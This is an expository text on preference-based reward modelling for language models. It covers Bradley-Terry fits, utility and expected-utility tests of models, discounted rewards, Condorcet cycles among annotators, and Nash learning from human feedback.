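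The usual justification for Bradley-Terry attributes choice frequencies to one person's random errors. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) instead attributes them to differences between annotators, whose bias towards one response over another follows a logistic distribution. Each annotator's choice is then fixed, and 73% is the share of annotators who choose a given response. On this account, the spacing between rewards depends on how much annotators disagree, which choices between gambles don't measure.

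### When the ranking is enough

Some uses of a reward model depend only on how it ranks answers. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Applying any increasing function to the scores would not change which answer is kept. Sun and colleagues therefore propose *order consistency* as the goal of reward modelling. A learned reward is order-consistent if it ranks any two responses as the true reward does, even when they answer different prompts.

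Training usually needs more than this. A *policy* assigns a probability to each possible output for each prompt, so for a single prompt it is a lottery over outputs. Developers usually subtract from the average score a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without the penalty, the policy would learn to give the highest-scoring answer every time, and the spacing between scores would not matter. A common penalty is a constant β times the new policy's average value of log(new probability / original probability). The policy that maximises the penalised average gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

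Suppose the original model gives the three answers equally often and β is 1. The new probabilities are:

| Method | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of two samples, either scale | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Penalised training, scores 0, 1, 3 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 84.4% |
| Penalised training, scores 0, 2, 3 | 3.5% | 25.9% | 70.5% |

Best-of-two sampling gives the same result whether three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 2 and 3, but penalised training produces the middle answer more than twice as often with the second set of rewards.

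Since best-of-n sampling needs only a ranking, Sun and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with an ordinary classifier. They trained it to predict from a single response whether that response had won its comparison, and used its log-odds as the score. In more than 12,000 runs with six open language models, they compared this score with a Bradley-Terry reward by using each to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifier generally picked better answers, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Another reward model supplied the labels in place of annotators, so a consistent true ranking existed by design.

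Even for best-of-n sampling, the spacing between answers matters once the learned ranking contains mistakes. Picking the middle answer instead of the best one loses 2 points on one scale and 1 on the other, so a developer who cannot remove every mistake needs to know which ones lose the most points.

### Trading one prompt against another

Training a language model to answer one prompt better can make its answer to another worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on recorded choices without a separate reward model. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked the loss on 100 test examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples had a higher loss at the end than at the start.

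To analyse such tradeoffs, they treat a policy as an act of the kind Anscombe and Aumann studied. The prompts are the states, and in each state the policy yields a lottery over responses. If preferences over policies are complete, transitive, continuous and independent, there is a reward r such that the better policy is the one with the higher total of

(probability of response y to prompt x) × r(x, y)

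over all prompts and responses. The reward may depend on the prompt, as in state-dependent utility, since the same response can be helpful after one question and dangerous after another. Another reward r′ represents the same preferences exactly when

r′(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive constant a and some numbers b(x). So each prompt may have its own zero, but all prompts must share one unit.

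Choices between responses to the same prompt cannot determine this common unit, even if they contain no errors. Suppose each of two models gives the better response to one of two prompts. Two developers may agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their choices are identical, so any training method that uses only those choices must select the same model for both developers, even though one of them would prefer the other model. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100, while another wins on two of the three prompts by making style improvements worth 0.2 each.

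Noise in people's choices does not reliably provide the missing unit for measuring differences in utility either. Nearly everyone would pick a response without an obvious spelling error over the same response with it, and accurate health advice over dangerous advice. A Bradley-Terry model would then treat the two improvements as about equally large.

Asking people to compare responses to different prompts would not reveal the common unit. Such a comparison shows only which response is better, and the developer needs to know which *improvement* is larger. Sun and colleagues simulated these comparisons and did get better reward models, especially when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality. They attribute the gain to fewer labelling errors, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality.

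Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask how much a training method can lose by seeing only rankings. In one of their examples, a model cannot tell three queries apart and must use the same strategy for all of them. These utilities fit the example:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
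| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

If a labeller compares every pair of strategies on every query, A wins four comparisons, C wins three and B wins two. A Bradley-Terry fit ranks the strategies by their total wins, so training would select A, although C has the highest total utility. If C's utility fell to 0.1 on every query, the labeller would make the same choices, but C would be the worst strategy, with a total of 0.3. No method that uses only these choices can distinguish the two cases.

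Zhao and colleagues prove that the problem arises for every pretrained model and every training method, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. For some utilities, the best achievable model beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. They suggest that training on preferences may therefore suppress behaviors such as backtracking, in which a model rechecks its earlier steps. Like strategy C, backtracking may rarely give the best-looking answer to a single query but still do well overall. The theorem concerns the worst case, though, so we can't infer from it how large the loss usually is.

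### Asking how much better

Labellers could also report the size of an improvement. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 answers. The labellers said this took about 6–10% longer than picking a response. The researchers divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation to make them comparable, then fitted rewards whose differences matched these scaled amounts as closely as possible.

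One of their experiments comes close to a test on gambles. They built two models that differed on only three prompts and asked labellers which model they preferred overall. If a user's prompt is uncertain, this is a choice between two acts. With so few prompts, training on bare choices in effect selects the model that wins on more of them, while training on payments selects the model with the larger total. Over 401 trials, bare choices led to the preferred model 83% of the time and payments 90%. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, payments were right in 92% and bare choices in 33%. (These add up to more than 100% because either model counted as right if the labeller was indifferent.) Counting wins was therefore usually good enough, but it did badly when the model with more wins had the smaller total improvement.

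They then trained a chatbot on the real payments. It favoured the preferred response on new prompts about as often as a chatbot trained with DPO (51.6% against 51.1%). It did better when they weighted the prompts by willingness to pay (56.7% against 52.8%), but worse on matters of style (55.6% against 66.7%). Its win rate against GPT-4 on a standard test was 5.9%, compared with 3.8% for DPO. So using the payments seems to have shifted the training towards larger improvements more than it raised overall accuracy.

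Whitfill and Slocum also argue against Bradley-Terry on the grounds that the distribution of reported amounts has a sharper peak than a logistic distribution. This is weak evidence, because the logistic distribution in Bradley-Terry describes errors in judging a given pair, while their data mix thousands of pairs with different true gaps.

Payments measure preferences in dollars, but dollars may not be the right unit for gambles. The labellers did not actually have to pay, and the method assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to them. A labeller might offer $1 to replace the worst answer with the middle one and $2 to replace the middle one with the best, yet still prefer the middle answer for certain to an even chance of the worst or the best. Asking her to choose between the gamble and the middle answer would test this directly. Whitfill and Slocum mention deriving ratings from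 lottery choices as future work.

### Testing fitted utilities on lotteries

A language model can answer thousands of questions about what it would choose, both between outcomes and between lotteries. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used such answers to test whether utilities fitted to one kind of choice predict the other. These utilities describe the model's own choices, not those of its labellers.

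They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them, repeatedly and in both orders. They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Because each outcome has its own variance, the model can treat erratic answers about an outcome as noise instead of attributing them all to a small gap in utility. The fit improved with the size of the language model, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

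To test gambles, Mazeika and colleagues offered models lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from a model's choices about it and compared this with the average utility of its outcomes. The mean gap was smaller in larger models. They repeated the test with events whose probabilities the models had to work out. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be an average of the utilities of each possible candidate winning. More capable models again came closer to expected utility, with a correlation of −0.68 between the gap and a model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

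This is evidence that spacing inferred from noisy choices can approximate the spacing that determines choices between gambles, at least in these models. But the gap can shrink and still be large, and even a fairly small gap can reverse a choice. If the scores 0, 1 and 3 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the middle answer is at 0.33 and the even gamble should be at 0.5. If the model prefers the middle answer, the gamble's fitted utility may lie just below 0.33. The gap is then only about a sixth of the scale, but the scores predict the wrong choice. A stricter test would count such reversals, or use a linear program to find utilities that fit the choices between gambles and compare their spacing with that of the original scores.

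In a related test, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. One starting point might lead to the good ending with a probability of 70%, and the other with 20%. Each starting point is therefore a lottery over endings, and larger models came closer to valuing it that way. The fit stayed poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so the method does not fit just any set of answers.

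Some of their other results depend mainly on the ranking. When they asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They also report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which means it is indifferent between two sure outcomes. GPT-4o is now several generations old. If the trend with capability has continued, current models should come closer to expected utility, but that needs a new test.

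### Rewards that add up over time

An AI system that drives a car or carries out a long task takes many steps. Developers usually assign a reward to each step and add the rewards up, multiplying each reward by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not justify this sum. They give each whole course of action a utility when applied to lotteries over such courses, but that utility can depend on the steps in any way.

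For example, suppose someone values a conversation at 1 if she hears a certain joke at least once and at 0 otherwise. If she maximises the expected value of these numbers, she satisfies all four axioms, but no discounted sum of rewards matches the numbers. Hearing the joke in both steps is worth the same as hearing it only in the first, so a joke in the second step would have to add nothing. But hearing it only in the second step is worth 1 more than never hearing it, so the same joke would also have to add 1.

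Michael Bowling and colleagues supply the missing axiom, called *temporal γ-indifference*, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023). Write t·A for a step t followed by a lottery A over what happens afterwards. For every step t and all such lotteries A and B, the person must be indifferent between

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B otherwise;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A otherwise.

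By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, both options have the same expected utility. Multiplying by 1 + γ gives

u(t·A) + γ·u(B) = u(t·B) + γ·u(A),

u(t·A) − γ·u(A) = u(t·B) − γ·u(B).

The difference u(t·A) − γ·u(A) is therefore the same whatever follows t. If we call it r(t), then u(t·A) = r(t) + γ·u(A). Applying this to each step in turn, and setting the utility of no further steps at 0, we find that a finite course of action has the utility

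r(t₁) + γ·r(t₂) + γ²·r(t₃) + …

If γ is positive, the axiom implies that the first step never changes how she ranks what comes after it. Two comparisons can show a violation, as when she prefers hearing the joke to not hearing it but, once she has heard it, is indifferent to hearing it again. A developer can restore the sum by treating "hears the joke" and "hears the joke again" as different steps, much as Savage described outcomes in more detail to save P3, but the reward then has to depend on what has already happened.

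### What the labeller expects to happen next

Labellers often see only part of a course of action, such as a short clip of a car driving. The usual *partial-return model* puts the discounted sum of the rewards within each clip into the Bradley-Terry formula. It therefore assumes that labellers ignore both accidents that could have happened and what happens after the clip.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) compares it with two alternatives. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues developed one of them, the *regret model*, which scores each action by its *advantage*. An action's advantage is the total reward expected if the system takes that action and then behaves perfectly, minus the total expected if it behaves perfectly from the start. The best action has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages. Dandekar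 and colleagues propose the other, a *belief-based model*, in which the labeller calculates advantages for the system she imagines, which may be far from perfect.

Suppose one clip shows a car turning onto a cliff road and the other shows it turning onto a safe road. Neither turn earns a reward in itself. The safe road leads to a reward of 0, while the cliff road leads to a reward of 1 if the car drives well and −1 if it doesn't. Without discounting, the three models predict:

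| Model | Score of cliff clip minus safe clip | Labellers who pick the cliff road |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 50% |
| Regret | 1 | 73% |
| Belief that the car drives well 30% of the time | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | 40% |

If 40% of labellers pick the cliff road and the developer assumes the partial-return model, she will conclude that the turn itself has a reward 0.4 lower than the safe one. But the labellers' choices reflect a gamble on how well the car will drive. As in Savage's theory, these choices depend on products of probabilities and utilities, so they do not reveal the labellers' beliefs either. The labellers would choose the same way if they thought the car had an even chance of driving well and put the loss at −1.8.

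Ideally, labellers would hold the beliefs that lead to the best system the training can produce. Dandekar and colleagues prove that if a labeller misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, relative to this ideal, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected total reward, or ten times δ when γ is 0.9. The proof assumes one-step clips, error-free labels and a system that learns a separate action for each situation, so it does not cover neural networks.

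They also simulated a system that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. It moved at random some of the time, and simulated labellers assumed various rates of random movement. The trained system's average total reward was:

| Rate the labeller assumed | Actual rate 0 | Actual rate 0.1 | Actual rate 0.3 | Actual rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
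| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Labellers with accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four actual rates. At a rate of 0.1, labellers who assumed perfect control gave a better one. At higher rates, their labels taught the system to walk close to the cliff, and it often fell.

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs affect their labels. They recruited 259 participants and kept 138 after attention checks and balancing the groups. One group first watched a video of a self-driving car behaving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. All then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). If we pick one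 person at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other is. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, and the effect was small. The crash video may have changed how much people cared about accidents as well as how likely they thought accidents were. Participants' written comments suggest that their opinion of the car's abilities changed, but the choices alone cannot separate the two effects.

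Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers recordings of the current system before they compare its behaviour, and updating the recordings as training proceeds. The recordings must be a representative sample, because showing only successes could push the labels towards riskier behaviour.

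## What happens when the pooled comparisons of many people form cycles?

Developers usually pool the choices of many annotators and fit one score to all of them. Even if each annotator's choices are consistent, the pooled choices may not be. Suppose three annotators rank three responses to a prompt:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
| 2 | y₂ | y₃ | y₁ |
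| 3 | y₃ | y₁ | y₂ |

Each annotator's choices fit the scores 2, 1 and 0 in some order. But annotators 1 and 3 choose y₁ over y₂, annotators 1 and 2 choose y₂ over y₃, and annotators 2 and 3 choose y₃ over y₁. These majorities form a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who studied such votes. Checking a single annotator's record cannot reveal the cycle, however many comparisons the check covers. Any two of the majorities fit a common score, so an analyst must check all three together.

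Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair is tied, a score that agrees with every majority exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Every pair then has a majority, so checking each triple for a cycle is enough, as it was for one person who had compared every pair of sure options.

The cycle arises because votes don't record how strongly each annotator prefers one response to another. If we knew the annotators' utilities on a common scale, we could average them, and the average could not cycle because it is itself a utility function. If each annotator assigns utilities of 2, 1 and 0 to the responses, from most to least preferred, the three responses tie. But we can't determine a common unit of utility for different people from their choices between responses, just as we can't for different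 prompts.

Pooled comparisons can violate the Bradley-Terry formula even when they form no cycle. Suppose half the annotators follow the formula, choosing A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and therefore A over C 98.8% of the time. The other half choose at random. The pooled frequencies are 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 74.4% for A over C, but under Bradley-Terry the first two imply 84.5% for A over C.

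### How likely are cycles in theory?

There are six ways to rank three responses, so a population can be described by the share of annotators who hold each ranking. When Liu and colleagues drew these shares at random, with all combinations equally likely, about 6% of the populations had a cycle. The figure is similar for a panel of three annotators who each pick a ranking at random, where 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%, form a cycle.

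Cycles become much more likely with more responses. If we divide n responses into separate groups of three, random rankings of different groups are independent, so the chance that three annotators produce no cycle within any group is (17/18) to the power n/3. The chance of at least one cycle is at least 43% with 30 responses and more than 99% with 300. Liu and colleagues prove that for any panel of three or more annotators with random rankings, the chance of avoiding a cycle falls at least exponentially as n grows.

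They extend this result to the *Luce model*, in which each response has a positive weight and better responses have larger weights. An annotator draws a first choice with probabilities proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. As long as the weights stay within fixed bounds, cycles again become almost certain as n grows.

In the Luce model, a random annotator prefers a response with weight λ to one with weight μ with probability λ/(λ + μ). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so a single set of scores fits the population perfectly. The cycles in Liu and colleagues' theorem arise by chance, because a panel of fixed size is a small sample and a long list of responses contains many groups that could form a cycle. If we keep the responses fixed and their weights differ, adding annotators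 makes the cycles disappear. The theorem is therefore a reason not to treat a small panel's majorities as the population's preferences, and it does not show that large populations have cyclic preferences.

### How often do researchers find them?

Developers often use language models as judges in place of people. A researcher can ask a model the same question many times, which makes its inconsistencies easier to measure. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models compare every pair within each of four sets: 50 jokes, 50 US cities (by population), 50 isotopes (by half-life) and 50 people whom a self-driving car might have to sacrifice. They asked each question repeatedly, using four wordings and both orders of presentation.

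They tested strong stochastic transitivity, which holds whenever a single score for each option and a single increasing link function explain the choice frequencies. For each triple, they took the frequencies of choosing the first option over the second and the second over the third, and measured how far the frequency of choosing the first over the third fell below the larger of the two. They then compared the average shortfall with the average in choices simulated from the best-fitting single ordering. In nearly all cases the real shortfall was larger than noise could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. The median excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points (Qwen 3.6 35B on cities) to 9.2 (OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas).

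In DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about cities, 5.7% of all triples violated this condition, compared with 13.8% of triples that included Denver. These figures aren't cycle rates, because a triple can violate the condition without forming a majority cycle.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model switches between several consistent orderings, much as a group of annotators would. A statistical model with up to five orderings generally predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a model with one. When DeepSeek compares city populations, Denver ranks third in two of the orderings and 41st in the most common one. Populations are facts, so these orderings reflect confusion rather than plural values. The proposal doesn't explain Gemma 4 31B's moral choices, for which the method finds just one ordering even though their shortfall is 3.3 percentage points larger than expected. Chawla and colleagues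 acknowledge that correlated errors could look like several orderings.

The method found three orderings in people's answers to the same moral dilemmas. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, protects doctors, executives and people who obey the traffic signal. The third, with 15%, is unrelated to the single ordering found for Gemma 4 31B. Such disagreement could produce cycles, but the paper's table of violations covers only the language models. Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena uses people's votes and found barely more inconsistency than chance would produce. However, those votes compare whole models across many prompts, which may average out disagreements about single responses.

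Cycle counts also depend on how widely researchers search. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats language models as candidates and measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters. It reports at least one Condorcet cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test. A high count is unsurprising, because a subject counts as cyclic if any three of the six measures produce a cycle among any three models.

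*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) defines a more direct rate for model judges, the share of instructions on which a judge's choices among three models' answers are not transitive. The paper also tests six prompt templates to reduce the problem, but *ELSPR* (2025) describes the improvement as limited. Cyclic choices are a problem for leaderboards that compare every model with one fixed opponent, because changing the opponent can change the ranking.

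### Which ranking does a fitted score reproduce?

A Bradley-Terry fit produces scores whether or not the votes contain a cycle. Suppose annotators compare every pair equally often, and write p(y over z) for the share who choose y. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in y's score makes no difference, which requires predicted wins to equal actual wins:

sum over z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = sum over z of p(y over z).

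Both sums cover all responses other than y. Adding ½ to each side, as if y had also been compared with itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with more wins has a higher score. The fit therefore ranks responses by their average win rate, which is the *Borda count* from voting theory. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, credit this result to Anderson and colleagues (2009) and to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024).

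The Borda winner may not be the majority's favourite. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two annotators rank y₁ above y₂ above y₃, and three rank y₃ above y₁ above y₂. Three of the five prefer y₃ to either alternative, which makes it the *Condorcet winner*. But y₁ gets seven votes across its two comparisons, y₃ six and y₂ two, so y₁ has the highest score. The fit predicts that 58% of annotators choose y₁ over y₃, although only 40% do.

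Whether this is a mistake depends on how strongly the annotators prefer one response to another, which the votes don't record. Two annotators put y₃ last, and nobody puts y₁ last. If every annotator's utilities are 2, 1 and 0, y₁ totals 7 and y₃ totals 6, so the Borda winner is also the best response on average. But if the three who favour y₃ see little difference between the other two and value y₁ at only 0.1, y₁ totals 4.3 and y₃ still totals 6, so y₃ is best on average.

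The result also depends on which pairs people compare, even if nobody's preferences change. If annotators compare y₁ with y₃ twice as often as each of the other pairs, y₁ and y₃ get equal scores. If they compare it more often still, y₃ ranks first. Adding near-copies of y₂ can also change the result by giving y₁ more easy wins. Procaccia and colleagues (2025) showed that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can protect the fit against such copies, according to Hollender and Kraiczy.

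Dong and colleagues cite a result by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that a reward model does respect majorities, and selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, when only one annotator labels each pair. When the labels cover every pair and contain no cycle, this follows because some ranking reproduces all of them, and the loss can approach zero only if the scores follow that ranking. But each majority here is just one annotator's label, which may differ from the group's majority. If each pair's label comes from an annotator drawn independently at random from the group of five, the labels reproduce the group's true majority ranking only 36% of the time. They put y₁ first 40% of the time and form a cycle the other 24%.

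### When everyone agrees

A reward model can score B above A even when everyone ranks A above B, because it shares its parameters among responses. If every response had its own score and annotators compared all pairs equally often, A would score higher. Anyone who chooses B over a third response would also choose A over it, so A would have more wins.

Hollender and Kraiczy illustrate the problem with a single annotator. Suppose each response has two features, and she scores it as half the first plus the second. Response a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.01, 0.01), so she ranks a first, then c, then b. We fit a reward that is a weighted sum of the features, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The comparisons with a dominate the loss because they involve a large difference in the first feature, so the best weights are about 1 and 0.004. The reward of c is then about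 −0.01, which is below b's reward of 0 even though she prefers c to b.

When several annotators disagree, the fitted reward can contradict a unanimous preference even without an explicit limit on the weights, because large weights increase the loss on every outvoted choice. Ge and colleagues found such a failure in 2024 with two groups of annotators and a linear reward. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible rewards can fail in the same way. For polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks of any fixed width with bounded parameters, some set of responses causes this failure.

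They propose changing which responses are compared while keeping the same loss. If the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, then, under some further assumptions, a linear reward agrees with every unanimous preference, even between responses that nobody compared. It can still conflict with majority preferences. Real comparisons are far from this ideal, so the result is mainly a reason to pay attention to which pairs annotators see.

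### What finer representations reveal

Dong and colleagues give an exact formula for their split of the avoidable loss into a part due to merging responses and a part due to inconsistency. For each pair, let p be the pooled choice frequency, p̃ the average frequency over all pairs that look the same to the network, and q the reward model's prediction. Write D(p‖q) for p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero only when p and q are equal. The excess loss, meaning the loss above the lowest possible value, is then

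average of D(p‖p̃) + average of D(p̃‖q).

The first term is called the *embedding loss* and the second the *agreement cost*. The split is exact because q is the same for all pairs that look alike, and p averages to p̃ over those pairs.

In their three-response cycle, each response beats the next with probability 2/3. A network that distinguishes all three responses has an embedding loss of zero and, at best, an agreement cost of 0.057 per pair of different responses. A network that merges y₁ and y₃ has an embedding loss of 0.057 per pair and, at best, an agreement cost of zero.

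Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the excess loss, for rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than the frequencies the network sees:

excess loss ≥ 2e + ½·ℓ²·C.

Here e is the average squared difference between p and p̃. The other quantities depend on a chosen margin δ. The quantity ℓ is the log-odds of a probability of ½ + δ. C is the probability that three random responses form a cycle in which every majority is at least ½ + δ according to the network's probabilities, with each cycle weighted by the smallest p̃(1 − p̃) among its pairs.

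As the representation becomes finer, e falls, while a lower bound on C rises. Dong and colleagues conclude that an intermediate representation may be best, but the loss need not rise when its lower bound does. In the three-response example, the bound is 0.056 for the coarse network and 0.018 for the fine one, although the loss is 0.057 for both.

In their experiments on jokes (the Jester dataset) and sushi, they represented each item with a pretrained text encoder and varied how many dimensions the reward model could use. As the number of dimensions grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, both in these experiments and for judgments of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). The rise in agreement cost shows that finer distinctions reveal choices that Bradley-Terry cannot fit, but these choices need not form cycles, because mixing decisive annotators with random ones, as in the 74.4% example,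 has the same effect. Where the total was lowest at an intermediate level of detail, the reason must again be limits on the data or the fitting. In their tests of direct preference optimisation, for instance, they averaged the scores of a fixed policy instead of refitting the scores at each level.

### Comparing options without transitivity

One can also stop requiring a single score. In the 1980s Peter Fishburn developed a theory of preferences over lotteries that allows cycles. It assigns a number φ(x, y) to each pair of outcomes, which is positive if the person prefers x to y, and φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). For lotteries P and Q,

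φ(P, Q) = sum over all x and y of P(x)·Q(y)·φ(x, y),

and she prefers P when this is positive. The theory is known as *skew-symmetric bilinear utility*, because swapping the lotteries reverses the sign and φ is an average over each lottery separately. If φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y) for some utility function u, then φ(P, Q) is EU(P) − EU(Q), so expected utility is a special case.

Suppose someone prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors, each with φ = 1. No sure option is best. Let P be the lottery that gives each of the three with probability 1/3. Against any sure option, P is equally likely to give something better, something worse or the same thing, so φ is zero. It is therefore zero against every lottery, which makes P unbeaten. Every other lottery is beaten by some option. For example, if a lottery gives rock a higher probability than scissors, she prefers paper to it.

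With finitely many outcomes, there is always an unbeaten lottery. A separation argument like the one that produced utilities from a finite record shows that either some lottery P has φ(P, y) ≥ 0 for every outcome y, or some lottery Q has φ(x, Q) < 0 for every outcome x. In the second case, averaging over the outcomes of Q gives φ(Q, Q) < 0. But φ changes sign when its arguments are swapped, so φ(Q, Q) must be zero, which rules out the second case.

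Fishburn's theory gives up independence as well as transitivity. For example, the person above prefers paper to rock, but she prefers an even mixture of rock and scissors to an even mixture of paper and scissors, with φ = ¼. The theory still requires a mixture of two lotteries to rank between them, so the people in McGranaghan and colleagues' study who preferred a mixture to either of its parts violate this theory too. Anyone who trades according to such cyclic preferences can still be exploited by the money pumps described earlier.

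Contradicting this model can also take more choices than contradicting expected utility. Each choice gives a linear inequality in the numbers φ(x, y), and there are n(n − 1)/2 of these numbers for n outcomes. By the argument used for expected utility, any contradiction can be found among at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 choices. For three outcomes, this limit is four choices, compared with three for expected utility.

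### Training against an opponent

*Nash learning from human feedback* (Munos and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models. The developer learns the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another, rather than a score for each response. Two copies of the model then play a game that each wins by producing the response the annotator prefers. If φ(y, z) = p(y over z) − ½, a policy that no opponent can beat is one of Fishburn's unbeaten lotteries. For the three annotators at the start of this section, this policy gives each response one third of the time.

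*General preference models* provide the probabilities and can represent a cycle by giving each response several numbers. Suppose we place y₁, y₂ and y₃ at equal distances around a circle, and let φ be the sine of the angle from one response to the next. Then φ is 0.87 for y₁ over y₂, y₂ over y₃ and y₃ over y₁, a cycle that we could not represent with one number per response.

In practice, training also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give the resulting policy. It makes each response's probability proportional to

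(original probability) × e^(W(y)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty and W(y) is the probability that y beats a response from the trained model itself. This is the formula for penalised training on a reward, with the score replaced by a win rate that changes as the model does.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without the penalty or ties, the game leads to a single response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. In their random panels, a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, its probability falls roughly as 1 divided by the square root of the number of responses. They conclude that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences where reward-based training would settle on one response.

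This protection is unreliable. In another of their examples, y₄ beats its three rivals with 53%, 52% and 51% of the votes, and the trained model gives y₄ every time. In the group of five annotators, it always gives y₃, which two of them like least. Cycles can also make the unbeaten policy favor a response that wins a smaller share of votes on average than another. Suppose y₁ beats y₂ with 90% of the votes, y₂ beats y₃ with 60%, and y₃ beats y₁ with 60%. The unbeaten policy gives y₃ two thirds of the time and the others one sixth each. But y₁ wins 65% of its votes on average and y₃ only 50%, so a Bradley-Terry fit would put y₁ first.

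Horwitz and colleagues object that Nash learning still maximises an average. A response that some annotators love and others hate can have the same win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable. They replace the average with measures that give more weight to bad results, and report better safety with no significant loss in win rate. They compare their method with other versions of the game, so their results do not show that the game improves on a single score.

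A single score has practical advantages. A developer can pick the best of 500 answers with 500 scores, whereas judging every pair would take 124,750 comparisons. If most cycles involve responses that are nearly tied, forcing them into one order does little harm. When a cycle comes from confusion about facts, as with DeepSeek's ranking of Denver, randomising among the answers would preserve the errors.
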